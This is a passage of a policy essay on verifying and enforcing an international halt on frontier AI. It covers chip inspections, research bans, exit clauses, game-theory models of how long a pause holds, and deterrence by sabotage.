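Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they would have to tell banned training from the permitted use of existing models. From outside a building, they could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Inside, they could rely on slow cables between chips to prevent training without blocking permitted use, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve users.

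Operators would also declare which jobs their chips had run, and inspectors could rerun a small sample to check that the results matched. If an operator had falsified 1% of its declared jobs and inspectors reran 300 chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. This check works only for chips that the operator has declared.

Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. That level of access is encouraging, but misuse of AI chips is harder to detect afterward. Inspectors can find that plutonium is missing on their next visit, but a chip used for a banned run last month looks the same as any other. They would therefore have to watch AI chips continuously. Devices built into the chips could eventually do this remotely, but the drafters expect it would take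 two to five years to develop ones that could resist a determined government. Until then, inspectors would stay on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

The draft would let armed forces and intelligence agencies use more automated checks at their data centres and admit fewer foreigners. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would do it in those data centres.

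A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, though no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The consensus rule would let either of the council's original members block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch refused to accept such a veto in 1946.

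The drafters partly make up for this by giving both countries all of the technical body's information and leaving their intelligence services free to investigate independently. They would also offer asylum to informers and their families. This could matter more than any inspection, since a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological programme.

### Why a limit on compute needs a limit on research

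A fixed threshold becomes less strict as developers learn to get more from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold every year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows how many years it would take for such a model to fit under each threshold, and for one chip to do the work that takes 16 today.

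| Yearly gain in efficiency | Under 10²⁴ | Under 10²² | One chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 8 months |

At the fastest rate, the ban would stop working in little more than a year unless governments kept lowering the threshold and searching for smaller groups of chips. The drafters would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

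Forbidden research is the hardest part of the agreement to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in former AI companies. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed.

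That reasoning assumes people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could let companies run them freely. A year later, Amodei wanted to slow down partly because AI systems were helping build their successors. If he was right, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are used for, and interviews with researchers would miss much of the work.

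That would be much harder, according to Barnett, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The model's weights also fit in about a terabyte, so a government that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy remained.

His plan uses nearly the same rules as the draft, but its purpose is to have governments act now so that they could still impose a halt later if they wanted one. He lists 15 developments that could take this option away and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model. A government that doubts the danger could accept this argument, because tracking chips is a small burden compared with a halt. He adds that a country would need much the same inspections just to slow AI development, so a verified slowdown would not be much easier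 to arrange than a ban.

### How far the controls reach into ordinary life

Search engines, hospitals and scientists also use the chips that train AI. Critics can object that a government could easily abuse the power to see what every large computer is doing and to question researchers about their ideas. Under the draft, governments could not even allow people to teach or publish the prohibited research.

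The drafters reply that very few private individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and that companies could keep offering today's AI services. They answer the concern about abuse of power by arguing that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. They add that American officials already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

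Scher and colleagues' reply about chip owners is convincing for now, but it depends on the ban on research. If that ban failed, one chip would soon do the work of 16, and the authorities would have to monitor computers in offices and eventually homes. Scher and colleagues say that watching consumers' computers might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. Their argument about power will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, because their proposal would certainly reduce freedom, while the loss of freedom it is meant to prevent might never happen.

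The controls would most affect countries that stayed out of the agreement. Members could not freely sell them processors made with 28-nanometre or newer methods, even the ordinary ones common in cars and household electronics.

### How a limit should end

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until researchers had shown, over several years, that they could make AI behave as people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI further. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks that before signing, governments will care about how the limits would end. He surveyed past arms and environmental treaties and found none that stated what would have to happen for its limits to become unnecessary. Their exit clauses mainly cover members that want to leave early.

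| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal | Members that left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 2 years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, though many members do not recognise this |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | None |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | |

Notice periods matter less if members can cheat without leaving, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention.

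A good condition for relaxing a limit would closely track the real danger, and everyone could tell when the parties had met it. Finke finds that these two aims often conflict. A fixed date is perfectly clear but unrelated to safety, and developers would spend the last months preparing to race. An absence of accidents is fairly clear, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident.

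Tests of safeguards can also miss weaknesses. In one test that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke would therefore leave the conditions for relaxing the limit until later. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. So a deadlock would help whichever side wanted to resume, whereas under Scher and colleagues' plan it would preserve the halt. That probably makes Finke's version easier to sign but less safe.

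He chose four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken that long. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. He would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

### The time to answer a secret advance

A country can cheat without giving four months' notice. Gan calculates how long a pause could hold when each side fears that the other will cheat without warning. He did this partly to test Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

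He assumes that a leading country and a follower six months behind have both paused. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets most of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it needs less time to catch up even though the capability gap is the same.

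Each side's payoff depends on what both do.

| Outcome for one side | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Gan builds these numbers from invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over AI is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

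This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs inspectors. Let m be the average number of times a month that they would detect a secret project, and w the number of months in which the other side can still respond. The project escapes detection for that long with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors catch it in time, the other side resumes work and both get 1.0. Cheating does not pay when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw), that is, mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383

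Inspections cost each side 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 by which a pause beats a race, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Together the two conditions give

w ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

Gan calls this the critical window. With less time than that, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

| Months since the pause began | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Does the pause still pay? |
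|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, well short of Plan A's five years. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
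| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both sides must do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Growing compute shortens the window, so negotiators could lengthen it by limiting that growth. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council could cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. Given Gan's calculation, this provision is central, but it would also be expensive for Nvidia and everyone who wants more computing power.

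Some of the assumptions make the agreement look stronger than it is. At the critical window, neither side would gain on average by cheating, but an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require inspections costing about 5.2, more than three times what either side would pay. If one successful breakout could mean extinction, as Scher and colleagues believe, the agreement would have to do more than make cheating unprofitable.

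Another of Gan's assumptions has the opposite effect. He treats a follower that passes the paused leader as having won, but in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to break out than this assumption implies.

Very high danger also weakens the leader's threat to restart the race, which holds the pause together. In Gan's more detailed simulation, a full-speed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let the follower win than race, so its threat would not deter anyone. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research during the pause, and the agreement then holds until about month 10. This differs from the simpler games at the start, where greater danger made restraint easier because no one could profit by racing.

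### Enforcement by force

Scher and colleagues' proposal would also let a member sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre if sanctions and other pressure failed. The target could be a member or an outsider, and other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

One objection is that an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe could start a war. The drafters reply that states already use force in this way, citing the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that written rules would make such attacks rarer and more limited. An attacker would have to name its targets publicly, say what would make it stop, and take no territory. They also think states would seldom have to carry out a clear threat.

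Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the rule might restrain a small country that stayed out of the agreement. That matters because the drafters think that if only the United States and China halted, the next developer would undo the halt within a couple of years. The rule is much less believable between the United States and China, because no American president could count on Beijing to accept the bombing of a Chinese data centre just because a treaty allowed it. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so either of its original members could block condemnation of its own attack.

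### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers without any agreement. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw its rival nearing a decisive lead in AI would disrupt the project, first by spying and covert sabotage and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back from seeking such a lead.

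Katzke and Futerman described the same attacks as the way a race could lead to war, but Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that fear of them would keep the peace. Their idea doesn't require trust or inspectors in foreign laboratories. It also avoids the problem Gan raised, that the victim of a broken agreement may be afraid to race, because sabotage stops the rival without a second dangerous project.

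A review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group in Washington, divides the argument into three steps, all of which must be true: China expects to lose its independence if the United States builds superintelligence, China is willing to attack to prevent that, and the United States then backs down. If each step had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only 34%.

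Sabotage is also harder to time than nuclear retaliation. A country can retaliate after an unmistakable nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, while the evidence is still ambiguous. It risks acting too late to stop the rival, or starting a conflict over a project that might have failed anyway. Sabotage also gets harder as progress depends more on algorithms and less on large data centres that can be bombed. Governments that relied on sabotage would therefore want many of the same things as the drafters of a treaty, such as data centres that others can see and agreement on which projects are too dangerous.

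### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation and a critic of deterrence by sabotage, proposes restraint, assurance and resilience. Under his proposal, a government would avoid racing for a decisive lead, give its rivals reason to believe it was holding back, and make its own society harder to harm with AI.

Resilience is the easiest to begin because, like Nixon's decision on biological weapons, it doesn't require rivals to reciprocate. A country that repairs its software or prepares for epidemics is safer whatever they do. Restraint and assurance depend on each other. A promise to hold back is worth little to a rival that cannot check it, so anyone who wanted strong assurance would still need to count chips and visit data centres.

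Resilience could also make an agreement last longer by reducing what a country would gain by cheating. Suppose, in Gan's example, that a well-prepared country kept a sixteenth of the control over AI even after its rival broke out. A breakout would then be worth 3.0 instead of 3.2. The critical window would shrink from 6.9 months to about 5.2, and the pause could hold until about month 27.

However, more resilience is not always better. If the country could keep an eighth, it would do as well by waiting as by racing, so its threat to restart would no longer deter its rival, which could still get a payoff of 2.8 from a breakout. The rival would have nothing to gain by cheating only if the country could keep more than about a fifth. These fractions depend on Gan's invented payoffs. Many defences would also take longer to build than an AI company's next model, and the drafters doubt that any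 defence could cope with every weapon a superintelligence might invent.
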